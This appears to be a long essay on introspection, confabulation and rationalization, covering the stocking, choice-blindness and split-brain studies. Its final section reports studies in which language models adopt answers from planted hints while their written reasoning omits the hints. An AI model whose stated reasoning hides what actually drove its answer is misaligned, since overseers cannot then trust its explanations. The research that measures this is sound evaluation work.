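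The interviewer then asked each person why they had made their choice. Nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or were talking to a madman. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered, but guessed that people who are used to shopping around hold off on the first things they see and favour the later ones.

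In another study, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Eight of the pairs were meant to make particular answers more likely. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide", an American brand, when later asked to name a detergent. On average, these pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

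These figures don't show that any particular student was wrong. If 20 in every 100 students gave the expected answer after learning the pair, and 10 in every 100 gave it without the pair, then about half of those who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. A student who mentioned his mother's washing may have belonged to that half. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this when they asked the students directly whether the pairs had affected them, and about a third said yes. For each answer, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of how many had really been influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. For some answers no students reported an influence, and for others many more reported one than had probably been affected. Even the students who said yes may therefore have been guessing.

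### The swinging cord

Nisbett and Wilson also relied on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps and other objects, and Maier asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people soon thought of a solution such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, and Maier then told them to find another. Few people thought, without help, of tying a weight to one cord, setting it swinging and catching it while holding the other.

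When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. The person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, people said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left. A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

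Even that third may not have remembered being helped. Maier first showed some people a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had already found didn't help. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had not. Twirling a weight seems like something that would suggest tying a weight to a cord.

People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. In a study of reactions to a film, 55 per cent of the viewers who had heard a power saw outside said that the noise had lowered at least one of their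 ratings, although it hadn't detectably lowered any of them on average. When the picture was out of focus, most viewers correctly said that this had made no difference.

None of this shows how often people are wrong in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes, and that they chose badly, because most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. Their failure is also some evidence for their view, since they were no better at predicting influences than their subjects were at reporting them.

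### Why people enjoy parties

According to Nisbett and Wilson, when people say what influenced them, they judge how plausible it is that a thing of that kind would have such an effect, rather than remembering the process. They base this judgment on theories about causes that they mostly share with other people in their culture. The report is correct only if the theory fits the case, and people can't tell by introspection whether it does.

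Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties and came up with the sensible answer that they like the company. He may have used private information only to check quickly that his six worst enemies weren't in the room.

On this view, people are often right about what influenced them. Someone who has just been punched by a stranger will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger, because the punch is easy to remember and is an obvious reason for dislike. Stockbrokers can say roughly how much weight they give to a company's earnings because they were taught how much to give. Nisbett and Wilson expect mistakes when the real influence seems trivial, such as an item's position, or when something else seems a more plausible cause. They also expect reports to become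 more stereotyped over time, because people forget the actual details and substitute typical ones.

Nisbett and Wilson limit their thesis to mental processes. They accept that a person knows what she is attending to and what she feels, and that she knows her plans and evaluations better than an observer does. They also say she may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention. So they could agree that the guest who left the party knew she intended to reach the shop, but they would deny that she could observe that this intention, rather than her boredom, made her get out of the chair.

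### When outsiders give the same answers

If people explain themselves with shared theories, outsiders who hold the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, had her spill coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether readers expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each of the five details had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

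The experimenters could estimate the real effect of each detail by comparing readers who had different versions of the file. The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
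| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everybody knows that good academic credentials should count. The observers were just as accurate on that rating, with a correlation of 0.98. Both groups were wrong about the other three ratings, and in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

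The shared mistakes are better evidence for this than the shared successes. Two students may give the same correct exam answers because both know the subject, but if they make the same strange mistakes, they probably used the same source. Likewise, the readers could have known why the woman seemed intelligent and still have agreed with the observers, who were at 0.98 and left hardly any room to do better. It is much harder to see why readers with access to their own thinking would make the observers' mistakes about why they liked her.

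Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that the similarity between the two groups is a confounded test of access. They also thought that demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment from which people can infer what the experimenter expects, could explain Nisbett and Wilson's data. This objection seems strong for the film, because the experimenter apologised for the noise before asking whether it had affected anyone. It is weaker for the stockings, because people said position had not influenced them even though the interviewer's question practically invited them to say it had.

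### What the averages could hide

In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and his colleagues had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. When they reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They also objected in principle that the thesis could not be proved wrong, because its defenders could take a mistaken report as evidence of a lack of access and attribute a correct one to the person having a good theory.

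The table needs to be read cautiously because each correlation compares averages for just five details. If we treat the five as a random sample of possible influences, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. The readers might have had no idea what made the woman seem sympathetic, or a very good one. Averaging also removes personal differences that the readers themselves might know about and an outsider wouldn't. If the spilt coffee put one reader off and made another warm to the applicant, and both knew it, the averages would show neither the effects nor the readers' knowledge of them.

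The charge that the thesis can't be tested is less convincing, because Nisbett and Wilson had said what would count against it. If their thesis is right, people can't explain their own judgements better than observers can. People who did so would have to know something that the shared theories don't supply.

Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that ruled out introspective access from the start. An experimenter discovers the effect of position by counting many shoppers' choices, but each shopper sees the display once and has nothing to compare it with. This explains why shoppers didn't know about the effect, but not why they were so sure there wasn't one.

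### Choosing homes and films

Nearly fifty years later, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, repeated the comparison with observers, this time measuring each person separately. In two of their studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes, which varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards they said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. Some models allowed for shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, which earlier researchers had wrongly assumed nobody took.

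The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the fitted ones was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in the other. It was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such participants lowered the three averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

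People were less accurate in reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified their whole method, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

The observers in this experiment had a much better chance of judging accurately than the ones Nisbett and Bellows used. Each saw all the choices of one participant, and received more money for judging that person's weights accurately. They still did worse than the choosers, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, against 0.80 and 0.57. Morris and colleagues considered whether the choosers might simply have had better theories about people like themselves. If so, observers of a similar age and background should have done better than other observers, but they didn't.

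By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, then, these people were aware of how they had chosen. Many experts would not have expected this. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. But individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured explained the variation, including how insightful people thought they were, so a person's confidence in her own insight is a poor guide to whether to believe her.

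The participants had several advantages over the stocking shoppers. They knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, they chose 100 times, and the researchers gave them a list of the nine features that might have mattered. The study shows that people can often say which of the listed features they went by, but not that they would notice an influence missing from the list.

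They also had real differences to choose between. *People confabulate with high confidence*, a 2021 paper that tries to reconcile the evidence for and against introspection, links confabulation to decisions that have weak internal support. Four identical pairs of stockings offer very little support for any decision, so people's reports about choosing between them may be unusually inaccurate.

### Thinking aloud and answering "why?"

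In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that psychologists had lumped together very different kinds of report. A person can think aloud, saying whatever passes through her mind while she works on a problem, or she can answer a question afterwards about why she did something. Ericsson and Simon thought that these reports draw on different information.

In their model, whatever a person is attending to is in her short-term memory, and she can usually put it into words. Once her attention moves on, she may lose it within seconds. Some of it reaches long-term memory, and she can recover part of that if the question gives her a good cue. If she never attended to something, she has nothing to remember, so she has to infer an answer when an experimenter insists on one.

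In two experiments, reports made during a task agreed closely with behaviour. In one, people sorted cards and stated the rule they were using each time. They failed to put the card where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials. In the other, people gave reasons for where they had placed each card, and the reasons fitted the placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. The second result is weaker evidence because a reason can fit an action without having produced it, whereas people in the first experiment said what they would do before they acted.

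People can often answer questions about their past behaviour without relying on memory. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people took a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first taken a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations and trembling. They tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for symptoms that the shocks were causing. The experimenter then told each pill-taker that he had taken more shock than average and asked why he supposed that was. A typical answer was that he had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 said that they had attributed their symptoms to the pill.

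Ericsson and Simon pointed out that nobody could answer such a question from memory. The man remembers his own shocks, but he has no memory of how he compared with an average person he never met. "Why do you suppose" also sounds like a request for a theory, so he supplied one. Ericsson and Simon argued that when outsiders can produce the same answers, this shows only that people didn't need to consult their memories, which may still have been there.

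Better questions can sometimes reveal influences that people don't report at first. In several experiments, people learned one list that linked item A to item B and another that linked B to C, which made them quicker to learn that A went with C. When researchers questioned them informally at the end, they showed no sign of having used B. But when researchers in a later study showed people each item again and asked what had come to mind when they saw it, most recalled at least one of the linking words. The "Tide" students might have done better with questions like these.

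Ericsson and Simon also noticed that in Maier's experiment, the people who failed to mention his hint had described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step did mention it. Perhaps some people saw the moving cord and recognised the answer immediately, with no steps in between to remember. But the people who credited the useless hint fit Nisbett and Wilson's account much better.

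The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Ericsson and Simon accept that, for many activities, people may not have direct access to their reasons and motives, or any access at all. A shopper thinking aloud in front of the stockings might have said "this one feels nicer" as she touched the fourth pair, but she would not have said she liked it because it was on the right, since she wasn't thinking about where it was.

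### What the stocking shoppers were asked

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that people who cite the shopper study as evidence against introspection commit two fallacies. The first, "equivocal targets", is treating the psychological causes of a decision process as the thing to be introspected, when the target should be the process itself. The second, "equivocal mechanisms", is confusing introspection with reasoning or with looking back.

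The complaint about targets applies easily to the stockings. A shopper might know by introspection that she compared the pairs, that she hesitated, and that the last one struck her as finer. She could be completely ignorant of why it struck her that way without misdescribing anything that went on in her mind. In the same way, a person can accurately report a headache without knowing that wine caused it.

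The complaint about mechanisms applies more strongly to some of Nisbett and Wilson's readers than to Nisbett and Wilson themselves. Nisbett and Wilson thought the shoppers had done something that only felt like introspection, and did not claim that the shoppers had introspected and got it wrong.

Even if the article is right on both counts, its defense of introspection is limited. People who ask "why?", as the interviewer did, usually want to know what produced the choice. If introspection reveals only the process and not its causes, it can be perfectly trustworthy and still leave part of that question unanswered.

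### The knit and its appeal

Suppose a shopper picks the right-hand pair and says she chose it for its finer knit. She may be right that she judged by the knit, but not know that the pair seemed finer because of its position. Whether her reason is false depends on how the position affected her.

She may have felt the pairs from left to right, found the last one finer partly because it came last, and chosen it because it felt finer. If so, the knit was her motivating reason. Her belief about it was false, since all four pairs were the same, but like Othello she still acted on it. Position was an explanatory reason that influenced her choice by giving her that belief. Her report is then true but incomplete, since it leaves out position. A causalist can accept it, because her belief about the knit was among the causes of her choice, even though that belief had a cause of its own.

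Alternatively, she may have reached the end of the row, felt she had looked long enough, and pointed at the pair in front of her, thinking about the knit only when the interviewer asked for a reason. If so, her report is false, and she has confabulated.

She may also have taken a liking to the last pair without knowing why, and this may have made its knit seem finer. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar when they showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, but his accent was the same. Most students who saw the cold version found the accent irritating and said that this had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the accent seem worse. A shopper like these students would sincerely believe that the knit was finer, and might have believed it before she chose, but she would be mistaking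 an effect of her liking for its cause.

We can't tell from the stocking study which of these happened, because it recorded only what people chose and said. An experimenter could learn more by putting a visibly coarser pair on the right. If shoppers then stopped choosing the pair at that end, the knit evidently mattered to them, even though position could affect how they judged it. The experimenter could also ask them to rate the knit of each pair before choosing. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people may often have been right to say that something else influenced them more than the factor under study. For example, a student could hardly have named Tide without having heard of it, even if he remembered the words "ocean" and "moon" well.

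The shoppers also denied that position had any effect. For many of them this must have been false, even if their first report was only incomplete. The question may have been unclear. A shopper could have understood it as asking whether she thought stockings were better for being on the right, in which case "no" was the correct answer and a worried glance was a natural response. She knew that position wasn't her motivating reason, but she wrongly assumed that it therefore played no part.

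A manufacturer can still learn something about what people look for in stockings from answers like "the knit". But a manager deciding where to put the most expensive pair would do better to ignore what shoppers say and count which pairs they pick up.

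## Can a reason constructed after the act explain anything?

A shopper who praises the knit of her stockings may have judged them by the knit before she chose, but nobody can tell from her answer alone whether she did. In other experiments, researchers have designed the task so that the reason a person gives could not have caused what she did.

An explanation worked out after the act can still be true. Dray thought people often have to reconstruct their own calculations. A guest who concludes on her way home that she left because she was bored may well be right. The problem arises when the consideration she cites played no part until after she had acted.

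### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick. He had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each one. When the participant pointed, he laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across, using his sleeve to cover the chosen photograph. The participant picked up a picture of the woman they had rejected, and the experimenter asked why they had chosen her.

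Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps when they happened. The researchers then asked them increasingly pointed questions, and gave them credit for picking out a swapped photograph even if they also picked out unswapped ones. Even so, participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps in total. They did no better when the two women looked very different. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

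Some explanations could not have been true. In the researchers' example, a participant points to a picture of a blonde woman, is handed a picture of a dark-haired woman and says she chose it for the dark hair. Other participants described the face they had actually chosen, for instance by saying they liked the woman's smile when the woman in the picture they were now holding looked solemn. In those cases a trace of the original reason had probably survived. Many answers, such as "she has a nice face", would have suited either woman.

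Independent raters, who didn't know which choices were real, scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices. In 2006 Johansson and colleagues analysed 391 explanations from a new group, using more than thirty measures that included pauses, laughter, hedging words and signs of lying. They found only two differences. People used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about real choices, but only when the experimenter had encouraged them to talk for up to a minute. With so many comparisons, two differences this small could easily be due to chance, and neither appeared in the 2005 explanations. The same methods revealed more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

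### Moore and Haggard's objection

In a commentary on the 2006 article, James Moore and Patrick Haggard argued that the card trick creates an unusual situation. Few people care deeply which of two strangers is more attractive. A participant who finds the wrong face in her hand may find it easier to make up a reason than to accept that her choice went wrong, and some participants may have suspected a swap but been reluctant to mention it. Moore and Haggard thought that finding the same effect in moral decisions would convincingly answer their objection.

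Johansson and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision. They also doubted that participants were hiding their suspicions. Of those who had noticed no swaps in the 2005 study, 84 per cent said they would have noticed a swap if anyone had tried one, and many were astonished to learn what had happened.

Later experiments tested more familiar and more serious choices. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then tried it again after the experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the containers. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*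 (Strandberg, Sivén et al., 2018) reports that in two earlier studies, one on moral questions and one on political ones, people accepted more than half of the answers the experimenters had reversed.

This seems to meet Moore and Haggard's challenge, though they were right that importance matters. Strandberg and colleagues found that people were most likely to correct a reversed answer when their original opinion was both extreme and confidently held.

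Moore and Haggard also distinguished knowing what one is doing from knowing why. They thought people are usually reliable about the first, because the brain processes that prepare an action also produce the feeling of being about to act. When surgeons applied a weak current to one region of patients' brains, the patients reported an urge to make a particular movement, and a stronger current produced the movement. Moore and Haggard doubted that people experience their reasons in this direct way. They suggested that we work out why we acted much as we work out why a tree fell. They therefore conceded most of what matters for self-reported reasons, since the guest's claim is about why she left, and nobody doubts that she knows she left.

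### The shovel and the chicken shed

In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a young man they called P.S. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of his brain. The left half, which controlled his speech and his right hand, received only what appeared to the right of the point he was looking at. The right half, which mainly controlled his left hand, received what appeared to the left.

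The researchers briefly showed him a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

The first part of this answer was probably correct. The left half of his brain had received the picture of the claw and had directed the hand that pointed to the chicken. But his other hand almost certainly pointed to the shovel because of the snow, and the left half had no information about the snow. He gave both explanations together, apparently without noticing any difference between them.

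P.S. could not report the snow because surgeons had cut the route that would normally have carried that information. He could have accurately said that he had no idea why he pointed to the shovel. His case shows that someone can lack the information he needs without sensing that anything is missing, but it doesn't show that people with intact brains lack access to their reasons.

The photograph study has a different limitation. The participant gave a false reason because she was wrong about which woman she had chosen. Anyone who believes she pointed to the dark-haired woman will look for a reason to prefer that woman. People seldom make this kind of mistake in everyday life. The guest knows that she left the party, and the stocking shoppers knew which pair they had picked.

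In the experiments, false explanations of swapped choices sounded as convincing as explanations of real ones, so a listener should give little weight to how confident, detailed or heartfelt a stated reason sounds. This similarity doesn't show that the explanations of real choices are false. If cashiers regularly accept forged banknotes, we can conclude that they can't tell forgeries by looking, but not that most of their notes are forged.

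### Coming to prefer the other face

Even if the dark hair had nothing to do with the participant's choice, mentioning it may still affect what she does next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people and then asked them to choose from all the pairs again. When people had received the face they chose, they chose it again 93 per cent of the time. After a swap, they chose their original face again only 57 per cent of the time. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure fell to 44 per cent, so more often than not they now chose the woman they had first rejected. The 44 per cent figure may exaggerate the effect, because people may fail to notice swaps mainly when they don't much mind which face they get. The 57 per cent figure avoids this problem because it includes every swap, noticed or not.

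To check whether people had come to like the rejected face simply by looking at it for longer, the researchers showed another group the rejected photograph for ten seconds without pretending that they had chosen it. These people kept to their original choice 78 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for people who had experienced a swap in the same experiment. Johansson and colleagues also thought it unlikely that participants had noticed the swaps and changed their later choices to please the experimenter, partly because in a related study people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they failed to report one.

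Strandberg and colleagues separated the effect of believing that one had made a choice from the effect of explaining it, which the 2013 experiments could not do. They asked 140 people to mark on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with twelve political proposals, such as returning control of Swedish schools to the state. The software secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over those two and two others with the person. Half the participants only had to read out their position, while the others also had to explain it.

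Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. A few minutes later they filled in a paper survey that repeated some of the proposals. Opinions had moved further towards the false answer when people had accepted it than when they had corrected it, by about 17 points in the group that had only read out their answers and about 26 points in the group that had also given arguments. After a week the effect was smaller, but 41 per cent of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original opinion, compared with 10 per cent of the corrected ones. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings.

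The researchers decided at random who had to give arguments, but the participants determined which false answers to accept, so the two sets of accepted answers may have differed in other ways. Still, the simplest interpretation is that defending an opinion made people hold it more firmly. Just believing that they held it also had a large effect.

People's beliefs about what they did seem able to shape their preferences even when those beliefs are mistaken. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports something like the reverse of choice blindness. When people reached the outcome they wanted through an incorrect movement, they rejected it with great confidence, and this also changed their later preferences.

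If a participant says "I chose her for her dark hair" and then chooses the same woman in the second round, the statement is false about the first choice but may help explain the second.

### What rationalization might be good for

A rationalization is a justification that someone constructs after an act and offers as the reason for it. Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, accepts that people often act from habit, emotion or instinct and then rationalize what they did, but he argues that this has benefits, once we recognise that the rationalizations are sincere.

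Suppose a woman drops a coin into a street musician's hat without thinking. A friend asks why, and she says that people who play in the street deserve to be paid. This had not occurred to her until he asked. Having said it, she is under some pressure to be consistent, and to decide whether she would also pay a bad musician or a juggler. Summers thinks that such pressure helps people work out which reasons are good to act on. He also thinks that rationalization leads us to establish meaningful patterns in what we do. Dropping the coin was an isolated impulse, but she may now come to see herself as someone who supports street music, and behave accordingly.

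In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2019) proposes a different benefit. On his account, people who rationalize an action construct, after acting, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational, and often adopt them. He thinks that habits, instincts and social norms often contain useful information in a form that people cannot reason with, and that rationalizing can turn some of it into beliefs.

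Cushman calls rationalization a useful fiction because the belief it produces did not cause the behaviour but may improve later decisions. For example, a man whose family never ate mussels in summer declines a plate of them in July out of habit. When his host asks why, he says that summer mussels can make people ill. If his family adopted the habit because a relative was once poisoned, he has recovered something true that he can use in new situations, such as deciding whether to eat oysters.

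Whether the new belief is true depends on what caused the behaviour. A habit that people acquired by learning from harm may well reflect a real danger. But the position of a pair of stockings on a table is unrelated to its quality, so a shopper who concludes that she prefers the right-hand pair for its knit has formed a false belief. In the card trick, the participant is holding the photograph because the experimenter secretly swapped it for the one she chose, so her inference about her own tastes starts from an event that had nothing to do with them.

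Cushman's critics have questioned whether the point of rationalization is to gain accurate beliefs. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that it mainly protects people's favourable view of themselves, which may keep them motivated but is still irrational. Kyle Stanford and colleagues suggested that its main advantage is to make people more predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* emphasises the drawbacks, arguing that rationalization typically makes people more confident than their evidence warrants and hinders them from examining their own reasoning.

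The political experiment supports this last worry more than it supports Cushman. Participants who argued for a false answer moved further towards an opinion they had rejected minutes earlier, although they had learned nothing new about schools. But the experiment was designed to mislead people, so we can't use it to estimate how often rationalization misleads them in ordinary life.

These benefits do not make the constructed reason the person's motivating reason. When the man declined the mussels, he was not acting on the thought that they might make him ill. His answer may still contain part of an explanation, because the danger explains why his family has the habit, and the habit explains why he refused. In the terms used for the guest, he has mistaken an explanatory reason for a motivating one. He was lucky to name an explanatory reason, since he would have said the same thing if his family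 had avoided mussels only because his grandmother disliked the smell.

### Giving a reason as a commitment

The philosophers Richard Moran and Victoria McGeer argue that people who describe their own minds are often doing more than reporting what they find there. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran points out that someone asked whether she believes there will be a war normally thinks about armies and governments, not about herself. Her answer makes up her mind, or confirms that she has made it up, and commits her to a view she can be asked to defend.

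Moran contrasts this with a patient who learns from her analyst that she resents her brother. She may accept the evidence yet see nothing her brother has done to deserve her resentment. She can then report it as she might report somebody else's, but she can't justify it.

McGeer adds that someone who says she believes or wants something gives other people grounds to expect certain behaviour from her, and they will complain or ask questions if she behaves otherwise. She also holds herself to what she has said, so her statements about herself tend to turn out true, partly because she makes them true. A man who promises to be at the station at six is a good source on where he will be then because he intends to keep his promise, not because he has studied his own movements more carefully than anyone else has.

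The woman who gave the musician a coin takes a position when she tells her friend that street performers deserve to be paid. The next day she passes a violinist, remembers what she said and stops to find some change. This time her reason for giving really is that performers deserve to be paid, so if her friend asks again, the same answer explains what she did.

A reason that someone constructs after giving away a coin doesn't explain why she gave that first coin. Moran's argument works best for questions that a person can still settle by making up her mind, such as what to believe or what to do. Making up her mind can't settle what made her reach for her purse yesterday. She can decide that giving was good and that she will give again for that reason, but this judgement about the act doesn't establish what caused it.

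A causalist will say that the commitment cannot explain the first gift, because it came too late to cause it. Those who explain actions by their purposes should agree, because she had no such purpose when she dropped the coin. D'Oro's view is harder to apply. If the real reason is the one that makes the most sense, years of generosity to street performers might make the commitment the best interpretation of the first gift too. Her later generosity would then have given her a reason for what she had already done. If her friend had never asked, the same act would have had a different reason, or none. This seems a good ground for rejecting the view, at least for reasons that people construct afterwards.

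Commitments also make reports harder to check. If the guest says she left because of the shop, her host might check this by watching whether she leaves later parties early when a shop is about to close. But after giving that explanation, she may start paying attention to closing times, or feel that she ought to. Her behaviour would then match her report even if she had left the first party out of boredom. Her behaviour at parties before anyone asked is much better evidence.

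Many actions last long enough for the agent to form a reason partway through. In another test, Gazzaniga showed a split-brain patient an instruction to walk that reached only the right half of his brain. The patient stood up and began to leave. When Gazzaniga asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. That was not why he stood up, but if he then went to the fridge, got a Coke and drank it, his stated reason probably explains most of the walk.

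A reason that someone first gives insincerely can, over years, come to explain what they do. Suppose a woman applies to medical school because her parents expect it. She tells the interviewers that she wants to help sick people, because that is what applicants say. Later she comes to mean it, and at forty she turns down an easier job because her patients need her. Her wish to help them then explains why she is still a doctor, but not why she applied.

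## Does the reasoning a language model writes produce its answer?

Unlike a reason that someone first thinks of after acting, a language model's chain of thought can be a cause of what it explains, because it is part of the input when the model answers. But the question is also part of that input, and something in it may determine the answer before the model writes any reasoning.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer by changing one sentence of the question or the reasoning and running the model again. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a text mentions what influenced the answer from whether the answer depends on the text. The results can differ, because a model might mention an influence in reasoning that had no effect on the answer, or omit it from reasoning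 on which the answer depended entirely.

### A hint that 15 + 27 is 40

To test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, a researcher can ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that a hint could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

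In a simple example from Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the question "What is 15 + 27?" is followed by a line that looks like a system message and gives the answer as 40. The model writes that 15 + 27 = 40 and answers 40, without mentioning the message. Anyone who saw only the reasoning would take this for an ordinary addition error.

A single run proves little about whether a message influenced a model's answer, because the model might have given that answer anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher asks a question 100 times without the message and 100 times with it. The model answers 40 twice without the message and 30 times with it, so the message probably accounts for about 28 of the 30. If the reasoning mentions the message in 6 of those 30 runs, the rate of mention is 20 per cent. This calculation excludes the other 70 runs because the message didn't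 lead the model to answer 40 in them, so the reasoning had no such influence to report.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small models science and general-knowledge questions with three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, a label in the question's formatting code, and black squares marking one of the options. They counted only cases in which the hint changed the answer. In every combination of model, hint and question set, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80 per cent of these cases. They describe this as consistent with earlier work, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. With two larger models, the omission rate was as low as 65 per cent on one set of questions.

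Another language model classified each text by whether it mentioned the hint. It found only 31 per cent of the mentions that the researchers found by hand, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. The missed and false mentions roughly cancel out in the total, so the overall rate may be about right, but the classification of any single text is unreliable.

Mehta tested eleven models in December 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on multiple-choice exam questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials. The rate ranged from 2 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 57 per cent for Qwen3-235B, which Mehta tested far less often than the others. But these percentages include the trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly.

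Mehta's other figures allow a better estimate. In the main experiment, models gave the hinted answer 1,281 times, and their reasoning did not mention the hint in 382 of these cases (30 per cent). In about a third of all trials, the instructions told the model to look for hints and report them. Every response in those trials counted as mentioning a hint, so the omission rate under ordinary instructions must be higher than 30 per cent. However, Mehta attributed every answer that matched the hint to the hint, although models also make mistakes without hints.

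How often models mentioned a hint in their reasoning also depended on the kind of hint. In another experiment, models followed a hint that cited a textbook about as often as one that cited the opinion of a user who was usually right (41 and 45 per cent of the time). But they mentioned the textbook in their reasoning in 72 per cent of trials and the user's opinion in only 44 per cent.

Instructing models to report hints is not an easy remedy. When Mehta did this with questions that contained no hint, 68 per cent of the responses still counted as reporting one. Some of these may be miscounts, because Mehta searched for words such as "hint", which would presumably have counted "I see no hints", and did not have people check the results. More generally, reasoning that mentioned everything in the question would pass any test that looked only for omissions. Cheah and colleagues therefore score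 explanations on whether they mention an influence when it changed the answer and leave it out when it didn't.

### The same comparison asked both ways round

Planted hints are unusual, and a model might handle ordinary questions differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked for the same comparison in both directions to look for influences that nobody had planted.

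In one example, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that the two places are on different continents, so neither is meaningfully south of the other, and also answered no. They asked each question 200 times, and the model answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each line of reasoning looks acceptable by itself, but no single rule about what "south of" means supports both.

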